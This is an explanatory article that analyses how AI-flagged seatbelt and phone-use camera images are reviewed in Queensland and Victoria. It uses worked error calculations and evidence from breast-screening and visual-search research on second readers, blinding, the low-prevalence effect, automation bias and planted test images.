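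The contractors' pass rates raise a similar problem, because they do not measure how often the software is right. People reject about 95 per cent of the images it flags, but the contractors can reject an image because it is too unclear to use as evidence, and Jenoptik also rejects images from invalid sessions. Some of the rejected images show real offences, so the share of flagged images that show an offence could be higher than 5 per cent. It could also be lower, because some of the cases that the contractors pass on show no offence.

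The filter could still be well made even if its precision really is about 5 per cent. The loose filter in the worked example caught 98 per cent of offences with a precision of 6.6 per cent.

The final authorities also reject cases for reasons other than a misread picture. In its 2024 assessment, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads mentioned incidents that staff rejected "for some other reason" even though an offence had occurred. A recorded seatbelt exemption could also lead an officer to reject a case in which the contractor correctly identified a person not wearing a belt. The 17 per cent of cases that the Revenue Office rejects is therefore not the contractor's error rate.

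The largest gap in the published counts is the images that nobody reviews. Queensland's filter rejected about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. If one in 10,000 involved a real offence, the filter missed more than 20,000 offences, equal to about 18 per cent of the fines issued. None of the four published counts would include these offences, because they cover only the cases that the filter passes on.

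Agreement between the two states' pass rates does not solve the problem either, because reviewers in both could be making the same error, such as mistaking wallets for phones. The agreement may also be partly a coincidence, since Queensland's contractor reviews assessments and Victoria's contractor reviews images.

VAGO concluded that Jenoptik's process identifies offences effectively and that the police process reduces the risk of incorrect infringements. The design of the process, particularly the use of independent verifiers, supports that view, but the counts alone do not. VAGO also found that the department had not verified some of the performance data Jenoptik reported about itself.

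In February 2025, a member of the Queensland Parliament asked the transport minister for the missing figures: the false-positive and false-negative rates from tests of the seatbelt system, and the share of fines that people contested successfully (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). The minister gave no rates. The minister confirmed that the camera supplier runs the software and carries out the first human review, and referred questions about the enforcement procedures to the Treasurer.

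## When a second reviewer adds protection

Three people look at a photograph before Queensland issues a fine, and four before Victoria does. Each extra reviewer can catch an earlier reviewer's mistake. How much protection they add depends on the rule for combining their decisions and on whether they judge the picture for themselves.

### Ways to combine decisions

Two reviewers can work one after the other, with the second seeing only the images the first confirmed, or in parallel, with both seeing every flagged image. A reviewer is "blind" if they don't know the other's decision and "informed" if they do.

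The authority also needs a rule for combining the reviewers' decisions. Unanimity requires every reviewer to confirm the offence. At the other extreme, a single confirmation is enough. A majority rule requires two confirmations out of three. Under arbitration, two people decide separately and a third settles only the cases where they disagree.

The table applies these rules to the loose filter from the worked example, which flagged 9,800 offences and 138,600 false positives. It assumes that each reviewer confirms 90 per cent of offences and 2 per cent of other images, that reviewers' errors are independent, and that each review takes five seconds.

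| Rule | Correct notices | Wrongful notices | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8,820 | 2,772 | 206 |
| Two must agree, one after the other | 7,938 | 55 | 222 |
| Two must agree, in parallel | 7,938 | 55 | 412 |
| One confirmation out of two is enough | 9,702 | 5,489 | 412 |
| Majority of three | 9,526 | 164 | 618 |
| Two in parallel, a third settles disagreements | 9,526 | 164 | 422 |
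| One initial check, then two in parallel and a third for disagreements | 8,573 | 3 | 241 |

Unanimity reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and the one-confirmation rule does the opposite. Arbitration reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer, but takes twice the work. If the third person is as good as the other two, arbitration gives the same results as a majority of three with about a third less work.

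In breast screening with double reading, two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 examinations, the second reader added 612 recalls to the first's, and 82 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. In a study of 805,206 women, two readers with arbitration recalled fewer women than one reader would have and found more cancers, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms*.

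For fines, the improvement that takes the least extra time is a second reviewer who sees only the images the first has confirmed. This adds just 16 hours to the first reviewer's 206, because the first reviewer has already rejected 92 per cent of the flagged images. The arrangement in the last row, which Victoria's contractor uses before the police see a case, works even better but takes about 18 hours more.

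However, a reviewer who sees only confirmed images cannot be blind to the earlier decision, because it was the same for every image they receive. Victoria's two verifiers can be blind to each other's decisions, but they know that the initial reviewer let the image through. To hide that, the contractor would have to mix in images that the initial reviewer rejected. In the example, adding one rejected image for every confirmed one would give a second reviewer another 16 hours of work.

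### The argument for a second reviewer

The fall from 2,772 wrongful notices to 55 follows from three premises:

- Each reviewer has some skill, meaning that they confirm a larger share of real offences than of other images.
- Their errors are independent, so a picture that misled one reviewer is no more likely than any other false positive to mislead the next.
- Each reviewer works as hard as they would alone.

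A second reviewer needs skill to be useful. Someone who confirmed half of all images at random would halve the wrongful notices but also the correct ones, so 24 per cent of notices would still be wrongful. The skill premise is the easiest to satisfy, since even a poor reviewer is usually better than chance. But the second reviewer needs skill on the images that got past the first, which are likely to be the hard ones.

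### When the same picture misleads everyone

Suppose that the second reviewer also wrongly confirms 30 per cent of the 2,772 surviving false positives, because dark or blurred images mislead everyone. Then 832 wrongful notices remain, instead of the 55 expected if the reviewers' errors were independent, and about 9.5 per cent of all notices are wrongful. The second reviewer still removes 70 per cent of the errors, which is well worth 16 hours. More reviewers would hardly help if those 832 images mislead everyone, because a third and a fourth person would confirm them too.

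No published camera figures show whether 30 per cent is realistic, but breast screening gives an idea. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. For 382,490 of them, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

By a rough calculation from their counts, the second reader recalled 3.9 per cent of all the women in this blinded group in whom screening found no cancer, but about 55 per cent of those whom the first reader had already recalled. The second reader was therefore about 14 times as likely as usual to recall a woman unnecessarily if the first reader had done so, even without seeing the first reader's decision. Harmless features that look like cancer probably explain much of this.

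If the second reviewer of traffic images wrongly approved 55 per cent of the surviving false positives, about 1,525 wrongful notices would remain, or 16 per cent of the total. This isn't a forecast, because X-rays and pictures of drivers are very different, but it does make 30 per cent look like a reasonable assumption rather than a pessimistic one.

Readers could also share errors because they tire at the same time. In the UK, both readers used to go through each batch of about 40 women's X-rays in the same order, so both would be tired by the last ones. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* describes a large trial that changed the second reader's order. The change had no effect on cancer detection, and towards the end of a batch readers recalled fewer women without finding fewer cancers. Shared fatigue seems to have mattered little there, though a camera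 reviewer's shift is much longer than the time it takes to read a batch of 40.

If the problem is the image itself, different evidence, such as South Australia's video or Queensland's exemption records, will help more than a second reviewer.

### Effort when people share responsibility

People often put less effort into a task when they share it with others. Psychologists call this social loafing, and researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have tested whether it undermines double checks.

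Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people do three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. One job was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result would count. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while people with a partner fully checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, but the difference from 112 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

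The system in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two experiments that measured both. People who shared the job and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* had already found that expecting individual feedback kept people checking.

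These results matter for fines because the pair succeeded if either person noticed the failure. Similarly, when both reviewers must approve a fine, either one can stop a wrongful fine by rejecting it. If each reviewer checks less carefully because the other is there, the authority pays for a second review that may add no protection.

The participants in those experiments had other work to do at the same time, and their partner worked alongside them. Camera reviewers mostly have one job and work one after another. Cymek (2024) tested a setup closer to this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the researchers could record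 how much they searched and for how long.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, nobody saw a partner's marks. People who thought they had a partner searched as long and as widely as those working alone. A person alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and a pair found 71 per cent. This is slightly more than the roughly 64 per cent that two independent solo searchers would find, so the 2018 result did not recur under these conditions. Pairs also made more false alarms, 3.0 against 1.6 over the whole set, because a mark by either person counted.

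This experiment also supports the premise that reviewers err independently, but its setting made independent errors more likely. The letters lay at random places in random noise, so a searcher who missed one had often looked too quickly. In an enforcement image, a wallet that looks exactly like a phone will mislead a careful reviewer as well as a hasty one.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second searchers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The researchers had placed these marks, all of which were correct. The second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on an image, compared with 8.9 for the first searchers, but they were not significantly faster than people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter of the images, the supposed partner missed all nine targets. The second searchers found 3.1 of them on average, and people working alone found 3.2.

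People who saw a reliable partner's results did less than the partner, but roughly as much as they would have done alone. The effect was larger in two of Cymek's earlier experiments with Manzey, in which participants had several tasks at once. Second checkers in those experiments cut their effort substantially, but only when they could see a reliable colleague's results. Cymek suspects that the heavier workload caused the larger drop, but no experiment has yet compared the same task with and without other work.

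A person checking after a machine can also miss more while appearing to work just as hard. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the rest received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but it missed five defects in the last 80. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. Both groups spent the same amount of time on the boards and uncovered just as much of them. The researchers suggest that people following the robot looked without paying full attention.

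That finding is weaker than it first appears, because the reported p-value of 0.029 (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. If the effect is real, an authority cannot detect it by timing its reviewers.

Neither study tested false detections, the error that matters most for fines. The robot and the supposed partner missed things, but they never marked anything wrongly. Camera reviewers never see what the filter missed, and their task is to reject what it or a colleague wrongly accepted. A person who stops looking for unmarked defects might still examine each mark carefully.

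Adding many reviewers could in theory make the process less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by Sagan, who studied security at nuclear sites. If each additional person made everyone about 15 per cent less reliable, two or three people would still outperform one, but a large enough group would do worse than one. The 15 per cent is an assumption, but the calculation is a reason to ask what the fourth person in Victoria's process adds, rather than counting each person as a full extra check.

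### Blind and informed second readers

Breast screening shows what happens when a colleague has wrongly accepted something. In the English data, Cooper and colleagues compared the 382,490 blinded readings with 736,701 in which the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

When the first reader had recalled the woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if they could not see that decision and in 33.0 per cent if they could. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Second readers thus seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions against it. For fines, copying a decision to act is the harmful kind of copying, because a confirmed case leads to a notice.

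Copying also prevents arbitration, because these centres sent a case to a third reader or a group when the first two readers disagreed. If the second reader went along with a doubtful recall, the case missed that extra review. After arbitration, 22.1 per cent of recalled women in the blinded group had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent in the informed group. The share of all women with a detected cancer was about the same, at 0.88 and 0.86 per cent respectively.

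Blinding probably doesn't explain all of that gap. Most centres used one method throughout, and first readers at the blinded centres also recalled fewer women, even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Those centres may have had more experienced staff. The researchers adjusted for differences between centres and readers but didn't assign the methods at random.

Blinding also leaves most of the shared errors in place. By the same rough calculation as before, informed second readers repeated about 62 per cent of the first reader's unnecessary recalls, and blinded ones about 55 per cent. If the difference is due to blinding, then blinding removed only about a tenth of the repeated mistakes. An authority should still blind its second reviewers, since hiding the first decision on a screen takes little effort, but it should not treat its reviewers as independent.

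The benefit of blinding also depends on the rule for disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a screening programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinding raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 75.5 to 83.1 per cent, but it also raised unnecessary recalls from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of women. Blinded readers disagree more often, which in this programme meant more recalls. If a fine required all reviewers to agree, the extra disagreements would lead to fewer fines.

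A second review can also be partly blind. In Scottish breast screening, the second reader starts without seeing the first opinion but can choose to look at it, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In the 83,265 examinations it analysed, readers' opinions varied with whether they read first or second. A camera authority could instead require the second reviewer to record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's, which would allow discussion while keeping the second opinion independent. Queensland's adjudicators, who considered talking about images vital to their work, might accept that more readily than a ban on discussion.

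### What carries over to fines

Reviewers probably copy a colleague's confirmation in camera enforcement as they do in breast screening, because in both fields they see an ambiguous image and a colleague's confident answer. Camera reviewers may be more easily swayed, because English breast-screening readers are highly trained and examine the X-rays of at least 5,000 women a year, while a second camera reviewer may see only images that someone has already confirmed.

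The benefit of a second reader in cancer screening does not transfer so easily to traffic enforcement. Letting either reader trigger a recall makes sense in screening because a missed cancer can be fatal, and further tests soon clear most women who are recalled unnecessarily. A traffic notice is itself the penalty, with no further test to clear the driver, who has to prove the mistake. The one-confirmation rule would produce 5,489 wrongful notices with the loose filter, twice as many as a single reviewer would.

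Cymek concludes that double inspection is most useful where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and less useful where the two are about equally bad. That applies to systems in which either inspector can raise the alarm. Where both must agree, the second person's role is to prevent false alarms, so double review is most useful where a wrongful fine is far worse than a missed offence.

### What reviewers should do when unsure

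A reviewer who cannot tell whether a driver is holding a phone can reject the image or escalate it to someone more senior. Rejecting it takes little effort and protects the driver, but lets some offenders go. Escalating it means the driver could still be penalised, and helps only if the next person can judge the image better.

Suppose a reviewer is unsure about 1,000 images, of which 300 show offences. With the costs used earlier (1 for a review, 50 for a missed offence and 500 for a wrongful notice), rejecting them all costs 15,000. If the senior officer confirms 90 per cent of the offences and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the rest, escalating them all costs 9,500. If the officer wrongly confirms 10 per cent, escalating costs 37,500. Rejecting and escalating cost the same when the officer wrongly confirms about 3.6 per cent.

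Reviewers escalate the images they find hard, so an error rate of 10 per cent is quite possible. Escalation therefore makes sense where the senior officer has more evidence, such as video, a second camera angle or an exemption record. If the officer has only the same blurred picture, rejection is usually better. An escalated image should also carry a note that the reviewer was unsure, because otherwise the officer may take the escalation as a recommendation to fine.

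The choice also depends on who pays for mistakes. A contractor that earned money for each case it referred would gain by escalating doubtful images. One that paid a penalty whenever the police rejected a referral would gain by discarding them, even though some would show real offences. The police have an incentive to avoid costly court cases, but the contractor shares it only if the contract passes on some of the cost.

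When two organisations review the same picture, each may also rely on the other, because contractors know that an official will look at it again and officials know that several people have already approved it. The 2018 experiments suggest countering this by telling each reviewer how their own decisions turned out. A contractor could, for instance, show reviewers which of their confirmed cases the police rejected. But if police decisions are the only standard, reviewers will learn to predict what the police accept, including wallets that the police mistake for phones.

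## Why human reviewers make mistakes on sorted images

Even when working alone, a reviewer makes errors that depend on how earlier stages sorted the images. Pass rates in Queensland and Victoria suggest that offences appear in perhaps 5 per cent of images at the first review tier and perhaps 85 per cent at the last. People tend to judge the same picture differently when offences are rare than when they are common.

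### Signal detection theory

Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgements with signal detection theory. It assumes that each image gives the reviewer an impression of how strongly it resembles an offence. A phone usually gives a strong impression and an empty hand a weak one, but a wallet can look more like a phone than a real phone does when a sleeve half hides it. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for offences and one for all other images.

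A reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell offences from other images, while one with a d′ of 3 rarely confuses them. Sharper pictures or better training can raise d′.

The criterion is how strong a reviewer's impression of an offence must be before they say yes. It works like the AI filter's threshold, except that nobody sets it and the reviewer may not notice when it changes. A reviewer can lower it without becoming better or worse at telling offences from other images.

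The best criterion depends on the prevalence, p, and on the costs of a missed offence, M, and a wrongful notice, W. If the two curves have the same width and x is the distance from the peak of the non-offence curve, the criterion with the lowest average cost is:

x = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p × W/M] / d′

When both errors are equally serious and half the images show offences, the logarithm is zero and the criterion lies halfway between the peaks. The criterion rises when offences are rare, because an image that looks suspicious is then more likely to show an innocent driver, and falls when offences are common.

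The table applies the formula to a hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 3 who treats both errors as equally bad.

| | 5% prevalence | 85% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion (x) | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| Offences missed | 30% | 2% |
| Other images wrongly confirmed | 0.7% | 18% |
| Offences missed per 1,000 images | 15 | 16 |
| Images wrongly confirmed per 1,000 | 6 | 27 |

Sorting therefore changes the kind of error each tier tends to make. The first tier should miss many offences but wrongly confirm few innocent drivers, and the last tier should do the opposite. This prediction comes from a model, not from measurements of camera staff.

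The two columns can also be read as consecutive tiers. At 5 per cent prevalence, the first reviewer confirms 35 images that show offences and 6 that do not per 1,000 reviewed, so about 85 per cent of the images that reach the next reviewer show offences. If the second reviewer has the same d′, they remove 82 per cent of the remaining false positives, compared with more than 99 per cent if they also used the first reviewer's criterion. The actual figure is probably lower than 82 per cent because reviewers' errors are not independent.

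The shift in criterion is reasonable, because a reviewer who kept the stricter criterion at 85 per cent prevalence would miss about 257 offences per 1,000 images while wrongly confirming only one image. But an authority may not consider the two errors equally bad. If a wrongful notice is ten times as bad as a missed offence, as in the earlier example, the ideal reviewer at the last tier wrongly confirms 4.6 per cent of non-offences and misses 9.5 per cent of offences. At the first tier, that reviewer would miss 60 per cent of offences, so a contractor's staff might reject most real offences while following the authority's priorities exactly.

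Real impressions may not form two curves of equal width. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* tested such measures on people inspecting X-rays of luggage and found that d′ was not valid for the task. When inspectors became more willing to say yes, d′ wrongly indicated that they had become worse at telling bags apart. Unequal widths would change the exact percentages of the predicted errors but not their direction.

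### Experiments with rare and common targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

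Some of these misses may happen because people who keep pressing "no" press it again before they have finished looking. When people can correct their last answer, they catch some of these mistakes. In a harder test with luggage X-rays, however, neither a chance to correct the answer nor a forced delay removed the effect.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually changed target prevalence from 100 per cent to zero over hundreds of searches. People's criterion shifted with prevalence, while their d′ stayed about the same. The time they took to say no also changed with prevalence, but the time they took to say yes did not. The researchers concluded that prevalence affects both how much an object must resemble the target before a person accepts it and how long the person searches before giving up.

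When targets are common, people may report one without having found it. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they had not seen one, press a button to report that it was there. They used the button more often when targets were common and the search was difficult. A reviewer at the last tier could do the same with a dark picture, assuming that most cases there are real.

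*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target prevalence of 1 to 30 per cent and one of 40 to 60 per cent. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. Professionals (radiologists and airport security officers) did not differ significantly from novices.

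Small experiments tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions they included had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of images, which is close to the contractors' pass rates. No condition in their analysis was near 85 per cent, so it supports the prediction for the first tier much better than the one for the last.

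The effect also appeared in a hospital. According to WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers when they read all the scans in one sitting, but 30 per cent when the researchers mixed the same scans into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Wolfe warned that the 30 per cent figure did not measure how well these radiologists usually perform. The rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap, because the two settings also differed in other ways.

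Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, used a task similar to one of Wolfe's but found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices. They suggested that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. If so, low prevalence would cause few extra misses when a photo clearly shows a phone in a raised hand, and many more when it shows only a dark shape in a driver's lap.

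Some kinds of target can also be rarer than others in the same job. In a game described by the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Camera reviewers could likewise become good at spotting phones held at the steering wheel but miss an unusual seatbelt offence that comes up once a month.

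### When the definition of an offence widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people accepted more doubtful cases when the thing they were looking for became rare. This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, which makes people reject doubtful cases. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent, and as it fell they started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The other students, who saw the same proportion throughout, did not change their judgements.

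The researchers repeated the test with 39 students and warned those in the changing group that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still occurred. It occurred again in a third study of 91 students, in which they asked some students to stay consistent and offered some of these a chance at a $10 bonus. They estimated that the effect was weaker with the bonus but stronger with the instruction alone. In later studies, people began to call neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

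Levari's participants never learned whether an answer was correct, which seems to explain much of the conflict with Wolfe's results. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) ran the dot test online and analysed results from 51 people, who each did it with and without feedback. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback after every answer, as in the low-prevalence effect, but more if they got none.

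A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes confirmed this only in part. People widened their definition if they started with the version without feedback, but not if they had just done the version with feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe recent tests with road hazards and blood cells in which people without feedback kept roughly the same criterion instead of widening it. Widening is therefore less certain in realistic searches than with coloured dots.

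For cameras, the risk is probably greatest for offences without a sharp boundary. A driver is either holding a phone or not, even if the picture hides it, but whether a seatbelt strap sits too far down the shoulder is partly a matter of degree, like the colour of a dot. If blatant seatbelt offences became rare and reviewers received little feedback, they might gradually start to treat strap positions they used to accept as offences. Fines would then fall more slowly than drivers' behaviour improved. Written standards with example pictures might help, but Levari's results suggest that just telling reviewers to be consistent would not.

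### Automation bias

The low-prevalence effect depends on how often a reviewer sees real offences, so it would occur even if a person had sorted the images. Automation bias comes from the software's suggestion about a particular image. Some trust in a flag is reasonable, but a biased reviewer trusts it more than the software's record justifies. At the first review tier, the two effects could oppose each other, because most images show no offence but the software has flagged all of them. At the last tier, both encourage the reviewer to confirm the offence.

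Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how deliberately wrong advice affected 27 radiologists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

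These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so they combine the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help given by right ones. Unlike reviewers in a camera programme, the radiologists chose among several categories and saw a different suggestion for each X-ray. A camera reviewer sees only flagged images, and if 95 per cent of them turn out to show no offence, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the flag. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies also warn of this opposite reaction, which they call algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm.

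*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a closer parallel to camera review, tested the effect of false positives. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19.

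With so few readings, the differences between groups are imprecise. Rating an image as more suspicious is also different from deciding to treat the patient. Still, the result suggests that a mark drawn around a wallet could lead a new reviewer to confirm it. But in mammography, even the most experienced radiologists were often misled, so experience may not protect reviewers enough.

The way researchers count automation bias can exaggerate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging with trainee doctors, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the suggestion. To measure the bias in its own reviewers, an authority would need to compare their decisions on the same images with and without the AI's mark, as the aneurysm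 study did.

### Fatigue, speed and production targets

Fatigue could lead reviewers mainly to miss more offences at the first tier and to approve more wrongful fines at the last. If tiredness reduced the hypothetical reviewer's d′ from 3 to 2 and they adjusted their criterion ideally, they would miss 68 per cent of offences instead of 30 per cent at the first tier's 5 per cent prevalence, but wrongly confirm hardly any more images. At the last tier's 85 per cent prevalence, they would wrongly confirm 45 per cent of non-offences instead of 18 per cent.

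The drop in d′ is an assumption, and fatigue doesn't always reduce it. Results from the large UK breast screening trial imply that readers became slightly better at telling the two groups apart towards the end of a batch, although those batches were much shorter than a camera reviewer's shift.

Less time per image could also change how thoroughly people search. Caruso and colleagues compared experiments with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds, and limits under 6 seconds, and found no significant difference in how much prevalence shifted the criterion. They caution that tasks with strict limits often used simpler pictures. A reviewer with five seconds for a cluttered photograph could therefore do worse than those experiments suggest.

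Production targets may do more harm than a time limit, because reviewers can meet them by giving the most common answer faster. At 5 per cent prevalence, a reviewer who spends five seconds on each image sees 720 an hour, of which 36 show offences. If they spend only three seconds on each of the other 684, they finish in 37 minutes. At the last tier, the quickest way to meet the same target is to approve cases faster. A quota of images per hour would therefore encourage the error that each tier is already prone to make. If a contractor instead set a quota of confirmed offences, its reviewers would have a reason to accept weaker evidence of an offence.

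### Planted test images

Managers can mix pictures with known answers into the images that reviewers check. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted it. The system is mainly used for training and monitoring, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

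Test images can also improve the search itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for the letter T among L shapes in blocks of 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in a single burst or scattered among the others. Students found more of the real targets in that block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. They also searched longer before answering that there was no T, an average of 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

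The benefit depended on how similar the test targets were to the real ones. When students looked for two different letters, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the test displays. Test pictures of phones at the steering wheel may therefore do little to help reviewers spot phones in the lap, and even less to help them spot seatbelt violations.

Earlier evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers had tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted images did not give higher sensitivity than having two people screen.

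In the model, adding 19 known offences to every 100 flagged images would raise the prevalence at the first tier from 5 to 20 per cent. If reviewers adjusted their criterion to match, they would miss 15 per cent of offences instead of 30, but they would wrongly confirm 2.5 per cent of other images instead of 0.7. For every 1,000 real images, about 8 more offences and 17 more false positives would go to the next tier. Becker's students found more targets without more false alarms, but a T among L shapes is a much clearer target than a phone behind a windscreen.

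Staged photographs would make the best test images, because the authority would know what the driver was holding and would not have to keep pictures of the public for testing.

### Feedback and changes to the task

Feedback on every decision can make reviewers worse at finding rare offences. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people who received it shifted their criterion for reporting a target about one standard deviation further towards "no" than people who received none. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that "no" was right, which probably encourages people to keep saying it. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from a single publication.

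If a contractor's reviewers were told only which of their confirmed cases the police rejected, they would learn nothing about the offences they had discarded. This would give them a reason to become stricter about confirming cases. Results on planted images would show both wrongly confirmed cases and missed offences.

Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated breast-screening task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to say yes. An authority should not copy this, because it would mean lying to its staff and would probably lead to more wrongful fines.

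Several attempts to make people search more carefully have failed. In one that Becker and colleagues list, an eye tracker showed people where they had not yet looked, but they searched no more thoroughly. In another, video recording improved detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect. Asking people to choose the object most like the target removed the effect, but it returned when they also had to decide whether that object was the target, as a camera reviewer must.

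### Hiding the AI's opinion and mixing in other images

Hiding the filter's score and any box around a suspicious object should reduce automation bias. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers called 12 more of the 30 readings unremarkable when they could not see the false marks. But reviewers also lose correct hints. One compromise is to show the box, like a colleague's opinion, only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

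Reviewers who cannot see the score still know that software selected the image. Mixing in images that the filter rejected would make selection a weaker sign of an offence, but it would also make offences rarer among the images reviewed. With one rejected image for every flagged one, prevalence at the first tier would drop to about 2.5 per cent, and the hypothetical reviewer would miss 39 per cent of offences instead of 30. Reviewers would also see pictures of drivers that the system is supposed to delete before anyone sees them.

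Adding images without an offence makes more sense at the last tier, where wrongful confirmations are the main risk. For every 100 cases at 85 per cent prevalence, adding 70 non-offences would lower prevalence to 50 per cent. The hypothetical reviewer would then wrongly confirm 6.7 per cent of non-offences instead of 18, and miss 6.7 per cent of offences instead of 2. In Queensland, where the Revenue Office reviews about 370 cases a day, this would add about 260 images a day, or 22 minutes of work at five seconds each. The added images would have to look like plausible offences, since reviewers would soon recognise and ignore images of empty hands.

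### Limits on session length

An authority can easily limit how long people review without a break, but the right limit depends on when their accuracy starts to fall. Becker and colleagues suggest that scattered test images could show when a particular reviewer's accuracy drops and they need a break. The authority could compare results from the first and last hour of each shift to set the limit.

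Reliably detecting whether a reviewer misses more offences late in a shift would take many test images. If a reviewer missed 5 of 50 planted offences in the first hour and 10 of 50 in the last, the difference could easily be due to chance. Pooling results over several weeks would make the comparison more reliable. At the last tier, the test should also include planted non-offences, because a tired reviewer there may still find nearly every phone but mistake more wallets for phones and approve those images as offences.

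## Errors the photograph does not reveal and what appeals uncover

Even a reviewer who never misread a picture would approve some mistaken fines. The data attached to the picture can be wrong, or the authority can apply the wrong rule. Some pictures are too ambiguous for anyone to read correctly, and others show a real offence but the authority blames the wrong person. Extra reviewers rarely help, because they all see the same picture and data. Often only the driver can notice the mistake, which makes appeals an important check on these systems. However, appeals are a poor measure of how often the systems go wrong.

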